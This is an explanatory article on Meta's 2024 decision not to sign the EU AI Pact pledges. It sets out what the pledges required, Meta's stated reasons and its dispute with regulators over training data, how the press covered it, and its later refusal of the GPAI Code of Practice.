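# Meta's Refusal to Sign the EU AI Pact Pledges (September 2024)

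## What the AI Pact asked companies to sign

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, runs the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme to prepare organisations for the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The scheme includes a list of pledges for companies. The Commission presented the first signatories in Brussels on 25 September 2024. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops the Llama AI models, was not among them. It had told reporters that it would not sign for the time being. In July 2025 Meta also declined to sign a weightier document, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Whether the first refusal foreshadowed the second depends partly on what the pledges contained, and they had less to do with Llama than the name "AI Pact" suggests.

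### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but companies did not have to do anything new that day because legislators had staggered the law's start. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the law firm's copy of the relevant provision, lists the dates as they stood in September 2024.

| Date | What would begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; general provisions, including a duty to give staff adequate knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") |
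| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; governance rules; penalties, except fines on those model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including transparency rules and the duties for most high-risk AI systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in products that EU safety law already covers |

A high-risk AI system is one intended for an area where the Act sets strict duties, such as employment, education or policing. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and be built into many products. Providers develop a system or model and put it on the market, and deployers use a system professionally.

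The legislators explained the order of the dates in *Recital 179*, part of the Act's preamble. They wanted the bans early because they considered the risks unacceptable, and they set an early date for general-purpose models because the technology and its adoption were moving fast. The bodies that would assess high-risk systems had to be working before August 2026. The original dates still applied when companies were weighing the pledges in September 2024. In July 2026, an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as set out in the amended *Article 113*.

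Under that schedule, most of the Act's duties were to apply two years after it entered into force. Recital 178 encourages providers of high-risk systems to begin complying voluntarily during the transition. The AI Pact turned this general encouragement into pledges that companies could sign.

### From the call for interest to the signing

The European Commission unveiled the Pact in November 2023, while negotiators were still finishing the Act. It did so at the fourth European AI Alliance Assembly, a gathering on EU AI policy, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023). In its call for interest, *AI Pact*, the Commission argued that generative and general-purpose AI had spread so quickly in the preceding months that "further urgent actions are necessary", even though many companies had already taken steps of their own. It wanted industry to start implementing the Act's requirements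 before the legal deadline.

In return, the pact offered participants support in understanding the Act and building internal processes. The Commission would also publish their pledges, expecting this to make their safeguards more visible and credible. Early joiners would also have a "first-mover advantage". The Commission listed no legal benefits, such as lighter supervision or a presumption that a signatory was complying.

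About 550 organisations responded. In May 2024 the Commission set out the Pact's structure in more detail. Inside Privacy's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact* (2024) noted that the Commission also added a more immediate purpose, since early action might curb misuse of AI before that year's European elections. The Pact would have two parts. The first was a network open to all, including universities, charities and public bodies, whose members would attend workshops and share good practice. The second was the set of company pledges, for providers and deployers of AI systems. The AI Office, the new part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, would run both.

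On 8 July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* that the Commission had postponed workshops on a first draft of the pledges because of more urgent matters. The workshops had been planned for June and July and were now expected some time in the autumn, with no set timeline. But on 22 July the Commission published draft commitments. According to Privacy World (2024), a law firm's blog, the Commission would take comments until 21 August, planned to produce a consolidated draft before a workshop on 4 September, and expected the first signatories by October.

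Interest grew over the summer. On 1 August, Kroet reported in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* that about 700 companies were interested. A Commission spokesperson told her that the September workshop would cover a new draft with a broader scope of commitments. Matteo Quattrocchi, head of EU AI policy at the networking company Cisco, liked the idea but was waiting until September for comprehensive information.

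That left companies little time with anything close to the final wording. If the workshop took place on schedule, it was three weeks before the signing event. This was evidently long enough for many firms. Table.Media's *AI Pact* (2024) reported on 16 September that almost 100 companies had already signed, though the Commission would not yet name them. By 25 September, the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) had announced more than a hundred signatories.

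The consultation seems to have left the basic design of the pledges unchanged. According to Privacy World, the draft of 22 July already had core commitments for everyone and separate lists for organisations that develop AI systems and those that deploy them. It also had the same focus on transparency and high-risk systems as the final text, and its core commitments covered the same subjects. The visible differences are small. In the final version, companies map their high-risk systems only "to the extent feasible", and the governance strategy explicitly aims at compliance with the AI Act as well as greater use of AI. Neither phrase appears in Privacy World's summary of the draft, but the summary may have left them out. The European Commission says the final version reflects stakeholders' input but doesn't list the changes, so it is less clear whether companies persuaded it to soften the wording.

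In November 2023, the Commission envisaged pledges that would detail concrete actions, under way or planned, and it encouraged companies to raise their ambitions within a defined timeframe. The September 2024 document instead lets a company pick from standard commitments and gives it "the opportunity" to explain to the public, in general terms, how it means to meet them.

### The final text

The European AI Office (2024) fitted the whole thing into about three pages. Every signatory took on three core commitments:

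- to adopt an AI governance strategy, meant both to encourage the use of AI in the organisation and to work towards future compliance with the AI Act;
- to map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems it provides or deploys in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk;
- to promote awareness and AI literacy among staff and others who handle AI systems on its behalf, taking account of their training and experience, the context of use and the people whom the systems affect.

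These commitments were ordinary. A large company that intended to obey the Act would need to know which of its systems were high-risk and put someone in charge of finding out. The literacy commitment closely follows the wording of Article 4 of the Act, which applied from 2 February 2025, so it was voluntary for a little over four months after the September signing event.

The optional part is longer and more specific, with ten commitments for developers and seven for deployers. Developers could commit to identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and to adopting policies to reduce them. Other developer commitments cover the quality of training and testing data, logs that make a system's operation traceable, instructions for deployers about a system's limits, and human oversight of high-risk systems. Deployers could also commit to human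 oversight, and to mapping the risks their use of AI poses to people's fundamental rights. They could promise a clear explanation to anyone harmed by a decision in which AI played a part. Those using AI in the workplace could agree to tell affected workers and their representatives.

By a simple count, five of the seventeen optional commitments across both lists concern marking or labelling AI-generated material, and two more concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Developers could commit to designing generative systems so that their output is marked and detectable as artificial, for instance through watermarks or metadata identifiers. They could also commit to giving deployers the means to label deepfakes (realistic but false images, audio or video of people, places or events) and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Deployers could commit to applying those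 labels, except to text that a human had reviewed and for which someone held editorial responsibility. Meta signed a separate code on much the same subject in 2026.

All of these commitments are promises to try, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word. Signatories "agree to make best efforts to meet or contribute to" the core commitments, and the optional ones add the qualifications "where relevant in light of future obligations" and "to the extent feasible". An organisation whose position in the supply chain kept it from meeting a commitment could declare that it would contribute as best it could. The pledges run only until the corresponding provisions of the Act apply.

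The Commission states explicitly that signing created no legal obligation. Privacy World had listed monitoring schemes among the plans for the pledges, but the final document contains no outside check and no penalty. Signatories agreed to let the AI Office publish the commitments they had chosen, and to report on the outcome twelve months after publication. The law firm Arthur Cox described the reporting commitment more softly in its September 2024 client update, *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that companies would be "invited" to report.

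Signing therefore carried little legal risk, though journalists and campaigners could hold a company to its public commitments. Waiting also had little downside, because a company that skipped the September 2024 ceremony could still join at any time until the Act fully applied. Since the 2026 amendment, that means August 2028 at the earliest. Companies could also sign the core commitments first and add others later.

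### Footnote 2, and the difference between Llama and Meta AI

The most important line in the document for Meta is probably footnote 2, attached to the sentence on transparency and high-risk systems. There the AI Office wrote that requirements on general-purpose AI models would mostly be handled in the codes of practice and "should not be included in the commitments" of the participants.

The footnote relies on a distinction between AI models and AI systems that is used throughout the Act. *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a model as an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own, because it needs further parts, such as a user interface. Llama is a model. Meta releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and other developers download them and build products with them. Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp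 and Instagram, is a system because it combines a Llama model with a chat window and the other parts people need to use it.

The Act's requirements for AI systems depend on the context of use, whereas its duties for general-purpose models apply however the model is used. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* lists the main duties for models. Providers must document a model for regulators and for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source releases have some exemptions. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that puts its own model into its own system has both sets of duties.

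Meta offered both a model, Llama, and an AI system, the Meta AI assistant, but the pledges covered only systems. Had Meta signed the relevant optional commitments, it would have promised best efforts to tell Meta AI users that they were talking to a machine and to mark the images the assistant generated. It would have promised nothing about documenting Llama or about the copyright status of its training text. The core commitments would have applied to the whole company, but their mapping exercise also concerned systems.

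This division makes some administrative sense, because the Act had already provided another instrument for models, the code of practice. A code is a voluntary document that the AI Office develops with outside experts, companies and civil society to set out in detail how providers can meet particular duties under the Act. A provider that follows an approved code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties.

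A code of practice therefore has a legal use that the pledges never had, so declining to sign a code is a different decision from declining the pledges. In September 2024, however, the code for general-purpose models did not yet exist. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) had invited model providers and others to help write it, and the drafting opened with a plenary on 30 September, five days after the Pact's signing event. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties for models took effect. The pledges did not cover those duties, which would apply to Llama a year before most of the high-risk rules took effect.

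## Meta's reasons and the case for not signing

Meta's public explanation was two sentences that a spokesperson gave to the press on Tuesday 24 September 2024, the day before the signing event. Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU’s Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* noted that the comment came by email. Reuters's *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* (2024) quoted much the same words, as did Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact*, which took them from the Brussels news site Euractiv. Meta had probably prepared one statement for everyone who asked.

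*Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024), in the Independent, includes the longest version of Meta's statement. Meta welcomed "harmonised EU rules" and said it was focusing on complying with the AI Act for now, but did not rule out joining the Pact "at a later stage". Its spokesperson also warned that the EU could miss a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of how AI might help innovation and competition in Europe.

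Meta declined to sign for now but could still join later, because the Commission had left the pledges open to new signatories. However, Meta's spokesperson gave no date or condition for joining, and a company that never intended to join could have sent the same email.

Reuters kept the qualification in its headline, but other editors dropped it. Bloomberg described Meta as "spurning" the pledge. The Independent described it as snubbing and rejecting the pact, though the article ended with the spokesperson's offer to reconsider. Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact*, reported a plain refusal. Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* instead overstated Meta's willingness to join. Citing Reuters, it said Meta was "ready to join" later, but Reuters had written only that Meta could.

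The only reason Meta gave for declining was compliance work. Its welcome for harmonised rules may simply refer to the AI Act, whose official title contains the phrase "harmonised rules on artificial intelligence". The warning about a lost opportunity came from a separate dispute, mostly about data protection.

### Bloomberg's explanation: open models

Bloomberg suggested another reason, without attributing it to Meta. People who download Llama can repurpose it with relatively little control from Meta, and Bloomberg said this could make it harder for the company to meet risk-mapping requirements.

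The premise is sound. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers, Meta confirms that it can't see what people put into a downloaded Llama model, or what comes out, unless they send that data to Meta or publish it. Meta could not meet a requirement to list the risks of every product that other people build with Llama.

But the core commitment was to map, as far as feasible, only the high-risk systems that the signatory itself provided or deployed. If a software firm used Llama to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm would be the provider and the employer using the tool would be the deployer, so mapping it would fall to them and not to Meta. The separate commitment to identify risks was optional, and the AI Office had excluded general-purpose models from the pledges.

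Mistral, a French developer of open models, also told Bloomberg that it would not sign, which gives Bloomberg's theory a little circumstantial support. But Bloomberg reported no reason from Mistral, and two companies are weak evidence. Meta seems more likely to have worried about appearances than to have had difficulty with the commitments themselves. If it had joined the "AI Pact", the public might have expected it to answer for Llama regardless of any footnote. That would be an understandable reason not to sign, but the spokesperson did not give it.

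### The case for waiting

A better argument for Meta, which doesn't depend on any theory about open models, is that the AI Act was binding and Meta would have to meet its duties on the statutory dates whether or not it signed. Silicon Republic noted that fines could reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses of AI and 3% for breaches of other obligations. Signing would not have reduced that exposure, because the Commission offered signatories no legal protection. Bloomberg also pointed out that companies faced no consequences for not signing.

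Signing would, however, have exposed Meta to more criticism, through its published commitments and the report due a year later. "Best efforts" is a lenient legal standard, but critics could still have disputed whether Meta had met it, since nobody had defined what it required of a company of Meta's size. If a company has promised nothing beyond the Act, campaigners can measure it only against the Act.

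Leaving the pact later could also have been awkward. Bloomberg recalled that when Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation in 2023, Thierry Breton, then the EU's technology commissioner, responded by tweeting "you can run but you can't hide". Bloomberg presented this as a warning to companies that reject voluntary initiatives, but because Twitter had joined the code before leaving it, the episode is at least as good a reason to be cautious about joining one.

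Delaying also let Meta see how the Commission and the press treated the first signatories before it decided. Meanwhile, it lost little besides goodwill.

This is a respectable argument for not signing, and Meta could have made it in good faith. But nearly all of it applied equally to Google and Microsoft, which both told Bloomberg they would sign. They faced the same law and the same reporting commitment, and had no more legal protection. So the argument doesn't explain why Meta chose differently from its closest peers.

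### Did signing compete with compliance?

Meta's own argument was narrower. Bloomberg reported that the company wanted to prioritise its compliance work, which implies that signing would have taken effort away from that work.

That is hard to believe for the three core commitments that the EU AI Office (2024) drew up. All were early steps towards complying with the Act, so if Meta was doing the work its spokesperson described, it was already doing much of what signatories pledged to do.

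The European Commission, which organised the scheme, reports that all signatories began internal work on governance, high-risk mapping and AI literacy, and that more than half went beyond the core pledges. The Commission is assessing its own scheme, and beginning internal work is a low bar. But that low bar also suggests that signatories could keep the core pledges with work they would have needed to do for the Act anyway.

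The extra work of signing would have been administrative. Lawyers would have had to vet the text, managers to choose commitments, and somebody to write the report a year later. That would not have been much work for one of the world's largest companies.

The argument has a stronger version that Meta didn't spell out. Meta's most pressing new duties under the Act were arguably those for general-purpose models, which would apply a year before most of the rules that the pledges anticipated. A legal team facing both could sensibly prioritize the duties for models.

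Even this version of the argument justifies skipping the optional commitments better than skipping the three core ones. Meta could have signed the core commitments alone and added others when it had time. The wish to avoid an extra public promise explains that choice better than a shortage of time does.

### The quarrel over training data

Meta had been in open dispute with European regulators since June, mainly over the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company wanted to train its models on posts, comments and photos that adults in Europe had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram.

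The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", which can allow a company to use data without consent if people's rights don't outweigh its interests. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) set out, on Meta's behalf, the company's plan to train AI on Europeans' data. Fratta said that Meta had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails since 22 May, with a link to an objection form, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

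On 14 June Meta announced a halt. Fratta said the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, had made a "request" to delay on behalf of its counterparts elsewhere. The commission's notice of the same day, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause" after intensive engagement. Cuthbertson later called this a ruling, but neither Meta nor the commission described one.

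The regulator's notice concerned only the training. Meta itself concluded that it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". As a result, the assistant was not yet on the EU market when the Commission invited companies to sign the pledges, although it was the Meta product to which the commitments on chatbots and generated images would most obviously have applied.

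In July, Meta extended the delay to its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the company would withhold its next multimodal model, and future ones, from the EU. Multimodal models can work with images, audio or video as well as text. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" and said that a larger text-only model would still be available in the EU.

Meta's statement did not name a specific law. The heise online article *Meta* said it was unclear whether the problem was the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large platforms) or something else. Axios, however, wrote that Meta's problem was with training on European data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act.

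To support this, Meta compared the EU with the United Kingdom, where it planned to launch the model. The United Kingdom has a nearly identical data protection law, and a Meta representative complained that EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret theirs. The United Kingdom also had no equivalent of the AI Act, which weakens the comparison. Still, everything else Meta published that summer suggests that Axios was right.

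In August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the complaint in The Economist with Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*, Zuckerberg and Ek (2024) objected to "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms", which sounds like a reference to the AI Act. But they never named the Act, and their main example was the halt to Meta's training. They argued that regulators had asked for the delay because the regulators couldn't agree on how to proceed, not because Meta had broken any law. They ended by warning that Europe would miss "this once-in-a-generation opportunity", the phrase Meta's spokesperson used a month later about the AI Pact.

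An open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, followed on 19 September, five days before the spokesperson's email. It has nearly fifty signatories, including Zuckerberg, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the heads of SAP, Spotify and Klarna. The telecoms company Ericsson, whose chief executive also signed, described the letter as "coordinated by Meta" in its *Open letter* (2024).

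Despite its title, the letter doesn't mention the AI Act. The signatories blamed data protection authorities for "huge uncertainty" about which data companies could use to train models, and asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" under EU data rules. *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* (Meyer, 2024) also described the letter as a plea for clearer guidance on training data.

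Only circumstantial evidence suggests that this campaign was the real reason Meta stayed out of the Pact. Meta was telling Europeans that their regulators were holding them back, and joining the Commission's first signatories would have fit poorly with that message. But data protection authorities had held up Meta's training, whereas the Commission ran the Pact, and the spokesperson linked the two only by reusing a slogan.

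### Llama 3.2 and its European restriction

On 25 September, the day the Commission announced the Pact's signatories, Meta opened its annual conference, Connect, and released Llama 3.2. According to Meta (2024), the new family included two models that could interpret images, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, and smaller text-only models. The image models were the first to fall under the July decision.

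The AI news site Data Phoenix covered both stories together and attributed the absence of the image models to the EU's unpredictable AI regulation. In July, Meta had complained about the regulatory environment in general. The release did not depend on the Pact, which did not cover models, and it is not surprising to launch a model at a yearly conference.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants worldwide rights but requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy, and the European restriction appears only in that policy. In the policy, reproduced on the model page for Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, the company withholds the rights to its multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. It exempts end users of products that contain the models.

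According to Meta's answers to developers, an American company may build a product on the image models, have developers in its EU office work on it, and sell it to European customers, but a German company may not build the same product. Someone who lives in the EU but works directly for a non-EU company may use the models for that job, but not for their own projects. The final terms were milder than expected, since Axios had reported in July that the decision could also stop companies outside the EU from offering such products in Europe. They still restricted European developers most, whom Zuckerberg and Ek had said open models would help. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

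The data protection authorities eventually settled the training question themselves. In September 2024, the same month as Meta's statement on the Pact, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, for a formal opinion. According to its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the commission wanted Europe-wide harmonisation and clarity, so Meta's complaint had some merit on this point. The Board issued its opinion in December. Meta then lengthened the notice period, made the objection form easier to use, added data filters and scheduled the training to begin on 27 May 2025.

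## How the Commission and the press responded, and the case for signing

The European Commission reacted mildly to Meta's absence. Its press release of 25 September 2024 did not name any company that had stayed out. Morucci (2024), in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*, quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier encouraging "all companies to join this initiative". In Bustamante's article, Regnier said that the Commission urged everyone to sign and expected more companies to do so over time, but that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions".

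Morucci also reported the Commission's view that the Pact helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. Meta's position was close to this, since it said it was busy with the compulsory work. No Commission official appears to have criticised Meta by name for not signing.

This restraint contrasts with Thierry Breton's response when Twitter left the EU's disinformation code in 2023, "you can run but you can't hide". But Breton had more leverage then. In the rest of his message, quoted by the Cyprus Mail (2023), he told Twitter that its "obligations remain" and that fighting disinformation would become a legal duty three months later, on 25 August, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He said his teams would be ready to enforce it.

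Twitter was also abandoning a code it had signed, which required signatories to report regularly on matters such as how much advertising revenue they had kept from spreaders of disinformation. It answered the press with a poop emoji. Meta had broken no promise and had replied politely, and most of the duties the pledges anticipated would not apply for almost two years. These differences probably explain most of the contrast in tone, though it may also have helped that Breton was no longer commissioner by then.

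### What the headlines added

The press was harder on Meta, except for Reuters, which wrote more carefully that Meta "will not immediately join". Bloomberg's "spurns" and Cuthbertson's "snub" both imply contempt, but Meta's statement expressed none. Agence Europe's headline, "notably absent", was accurate, as was "yet to sign up" in Euronews (2024), although "yet" suggests that Meta was expected to sign.

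Other journalists treated the absences as a setback for the EU. 9to5Mac's *Apple rejects new AI pact in EU* quotes a Politico report that the initiative had a "rocky start" because Meta and Apple "passed up on joining". Morucci thought the missing names were a bad sign for the effectiveness of European standards. Absence from a voluntary scheme is weak evidence for that, and Morucci also points out that every company would have to comply with the Act once its rules applied.

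The descriptions of the Pact were arguably more misleading than the verbs. Bloomberg called it a "safety pledge" and the Independent an "AI safety pact", but its core commitments were to write a strategy, make an inventory and train staff. The label had some basis, because the AI Office hoped to establish best practices for reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Still, someone who saw only the headline "Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact" could easily have thought the two companies had rejected limits on dangerous technology.

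Bustamante made a plainer mistake in a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. She wrote that signatories would have to prohibit AI that sorts people by political or religious belief, along with facial recognition databases built by scraping images from the internet, and ensure that their training data complied with copyright law. The AI Act covers these subjects, but the pledges covered none of them, so she greatly overstated what Meta had refused.

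### The companies that signed and those that didn't

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were the most prominent signatories. Agence Europe counted 115 signatories and Silicon Republic 116, as the Commission was still updating the list. IBM, Samsung, Snap and Cisco also signed. In August, Cisco's head of EU AI policy had been waiting for more information.

Several other companies had not signed either, although AppleInsider described Apple and Meta as "the two outliers". DigiTimes noted that Mistral, TikTok and Anthropic were also missing. X had declined too, according to Bustamante, and ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU's AI Pact* added Nvidia and Spotify. ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, noted that Mistral had been among the AI Act's fiercest critics. Unlike Meta, Apple had given no reason for not signing.

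The chief executive of the software company SAP signed the open letter on training data that Meta coordinated, and six days later SAP was among the Pact's first signatories. Evidently a company could criticize European regulators publicly and still sign the pledges. If Meta thought that signing would undercut its campaign, SAP did not share the worry, although SAP was not leading the campaign. Spotify, whose head had joined Mark Zuckerberg in making the same complaint about regulators, signed the letter but not the Pact.

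Luca Bertuzzi, the journalist who had reported the delay to the drafting workshops, thought that the pledges had been diluted and that not signing meant less for companies that only make models. The dilution is hard to confirm from the July and September versions, which look much alike, but the claim is more persuasive when the pledges are compared with the Commission's original plan of November 2023.

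His second point follows from the decision to leave general-purpose models out of the pledges. A company that only made models would have had few systems to map or label. Several of the best-known model developers still signed, including OpenAI and its smaller rivals Cohere and Aleph Alpha, though OpenAI is a weak counterexample because it also runs ChatGPT, which is a system. The argument does little to justify Meta's refusal, because Meta was also waiting to launch its AI assistant in Europe.

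### The case for signing

Meta would have had to do most of the core work anyway, so even modest benefits could have justified signing. Ceyhun Pehlivan, a technology lawyer at Linklaters in Madrid, told Bloomberg that companies joining the pact would "build trust among customers, investors, and regulators", while holdouts might face peer pressure and "risk being singled out for not joining".

Signatories also talked about trust. In Capacity's *Tech giants join 100+ companies signing voluntary EU AI Pact* (2024), the software company Salesforce said it was proud to sign and promised that its systems would meet the highest standards of trust and transparency. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the Pact's focus on literacy, deployment and governance fitted its mission. These statements are publicity, but they show where the companies expected to gain.

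Meta arguably needed the goodwill more than the companies that signed, because it had spent the summer in public dispute with European regulators. Promising its best efforts to tell Europeans when they were talking to a machine would also have required little of Meta, since its assistant was not yet available to them. But it was data protection authorities that had held up Meta's training, and there is little reason to think that a pledge to the Commission would have changed their minds.

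Companies could have much of the early contact with the AI Office without signing, which weakens it as an argument for signing. By December 2025 the Pact's open network had 3,265 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), and only about 7% of them had signed the pledges. The rest could attend the webinars without making any pledges.

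Signing gave companies workshops designed for them and a more direct way to report problems to the AI Office. Signatories used this channel to complain about the cost of compliance, the need for timely standards and guidance, and the difficulty of understanding how the AI Act interacts with other laws. The last complaint resembles Meta's about data protection rules. The Commission says the feedback contributed to its proposed Digital Omnibus, the package that led to the 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules.

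It is impossible to tell how much difference the feedback made, but Meta benefits from the postponement as much as the companies that filled in the reports. Influence is therefore a fairly good reason for companies in general to take part but a poor one for any particular company, especially one like Meta, which could also press its case through an open letter with nearly fifty signatures.

Pehlivan's warning about being singled out came true in the press within a day. Headlines named Meta and Apple, while most of the other companies that had not signed were mentioned in a sentence further down the article. The Commission did not single out either company, and Meta suffered no formal penalty. Morucci suggested that companies in the Pact might have an easier time once the Act applied, but the high-risk rules have been postponed, so it is too soon to know.

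There is also a public-interest case for signing, apart from Meta's reputation. Most of the Act's protections would not apply for two years or more, and companies that acted early could shorten that wait. The benefit depends on whether signatories changed what they did. Kris Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had complained that the Act relies too heavily on self-assessment, since "companies get to decide whether their systems are high risk or not". He told Silicon Republic that strong enforcement would therefore be essential. Signatories to the Pact also judged for themselves whether their systems were high risk, but the Pact had no enforcement.

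### What the first-year reports show

By 15 December 2025 the Pact had more than 230 signatories, about twice as many as at the launch, and 105 of them had sent the AI Office a progress report. Their strongest results were in AI literacy, where they described awareness campaigns, tailored training and practical guidelines for everyday use of AI. Many adapted tools they already had for complying with data protection law, and larger organisations shared expertise with start-ups.

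The Commission also says that participants often widened their activities or brought forward their compliance timelines after exchanges with peers. If so, the Pact served its purpose by making some companies act sooner. This is the best evidence in the Pact's favour, but it comes from the companies themselves, and in its summary the Commission does not name them or say how much time they gained.

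The total of 105 reports is less impressive than it looks. The Commission explains that the remaining reports will arrive twelve months after each company joined, so all 230 are not due yet. But about 115 companies had signed at the launch, and the Commission had invited companies to report at the December event, a year after it published their commitments. Even if all 105 reports came from the original group, around ten of its members had apparently not sent one, unless they had left or published their commitments later.

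It is also unclear how the Commission can say that all signatories have begun internal work on the core commitments when fewer than half had reported. The Commission may have asked the others informally, or it may be counting signing as starting the work.

The claim that more than half of the signatories went beyond the core commitments has a similar problem. In September 2024 the Commission had already announced that more than half had signed up to optional pledges, and it gave the same examples then as in December 2025: human oversight, reducing risks and labelling AI-generated content. The later figure could therefore be a count of promises. In a separate overview of achievements, the Commission illustrates the same "more than 50%" with different activities, such as free training and support for start-ups. Companies did these things, but they are not evidence of better human oversight.

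Even the progress on literacy is hard to credit to the Pact. Training staff had been a legal duty since February 2025, so for most of the year the signatories were doing what the Act required of everyone, including Meta. The Commission's summary gives no examples of the pledges changing conduct, such as a company redesigning a hiring tool after mapping it, or labelling synthetic images earlier than competitors that hadn't signed. It also doesn't compare the signatories with companies outside the Pact.

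The case for signing therefore looks reasonable but not strong. Meta passed up an easy way to show goodwill and a modest channel of influence, but the results give no good reason to think that signing would have made its products safer or put its preparations further along.

### Meta's absence since 2024

The Commission's spokesperson had told Euronews to expect a longer list of signatories, and the list did grow. But Meta was still not on the full list on the Commission's page in late July 2026, though a different firm called BIMeta was. Apple, Mistral, Anthropic, TikTok, X, Nvidia and Spotify were also missing, so none of the prominent absentees of 2024 had since signed.

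As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Meta had since joined the pact. It still can, but it would now promise less than in 2024 because some commitments, such as the one on AI literacy, have already lapsed.

Meta signed a different AI pact, with the White House, in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Meta among the companies that accepted a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Anthropic and Nvidia, which had also stayed out of the EU's Pact, signed the White House pact too.

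## Whether the 2024 decision foretold the 2025 refusal of the Code of Practice

Almost ten months after declining to sign the AI Pact pledges, Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, or GPAI Code. This refusal was firmer than the first and concerned Llama directly. In hindsight, the two refusals suggest a pattern, but Meta signed a different AI Act code in 2026, and two other well-known companies that had stayed out of the Pact signed the GPAI Code.

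### The refusal of July 2025

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the GPAI Code. The European Commission says that more than 1,400 participants sent in over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out how to build the copyright policy that the Act requires. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

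Meta objected to the code long before the text was final. On 4 February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called it "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels, as Stieffatre (2025) reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*. He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". In January, eight digital industry lobby groups had argued that the code would add requirements beyond those in the Act.

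Meta was briefly noncommittal about the final text. A day after its publication, Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Meta and Google wanted to study it before deciding. CCIA Europe, a trade group to which both companies belong, was already calling the code disproportionate.

Within about a week, on 18 July, Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". His reasons, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), were that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In the longer text that TipRanks reproduced, Kaplan also cited a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, which had asked the Commission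 to "Stop the Clock". He shared their worry that overreach would "throttle" advanced AI in Europe and stunt the European companies that build on it.

Kaplan did not identify any uncertainty or excessive measure in his post, so both objections are hard to judge. The letter also supports his case less than he implied. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the chief executives wanted a two-year pause because they found the rules complex and feared for Europe's competitiveness. A company could ask lawmakers for more time and still sign the code. Google's Kent Walker came close to this when he warned that the code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI" but committed Google to signing it.

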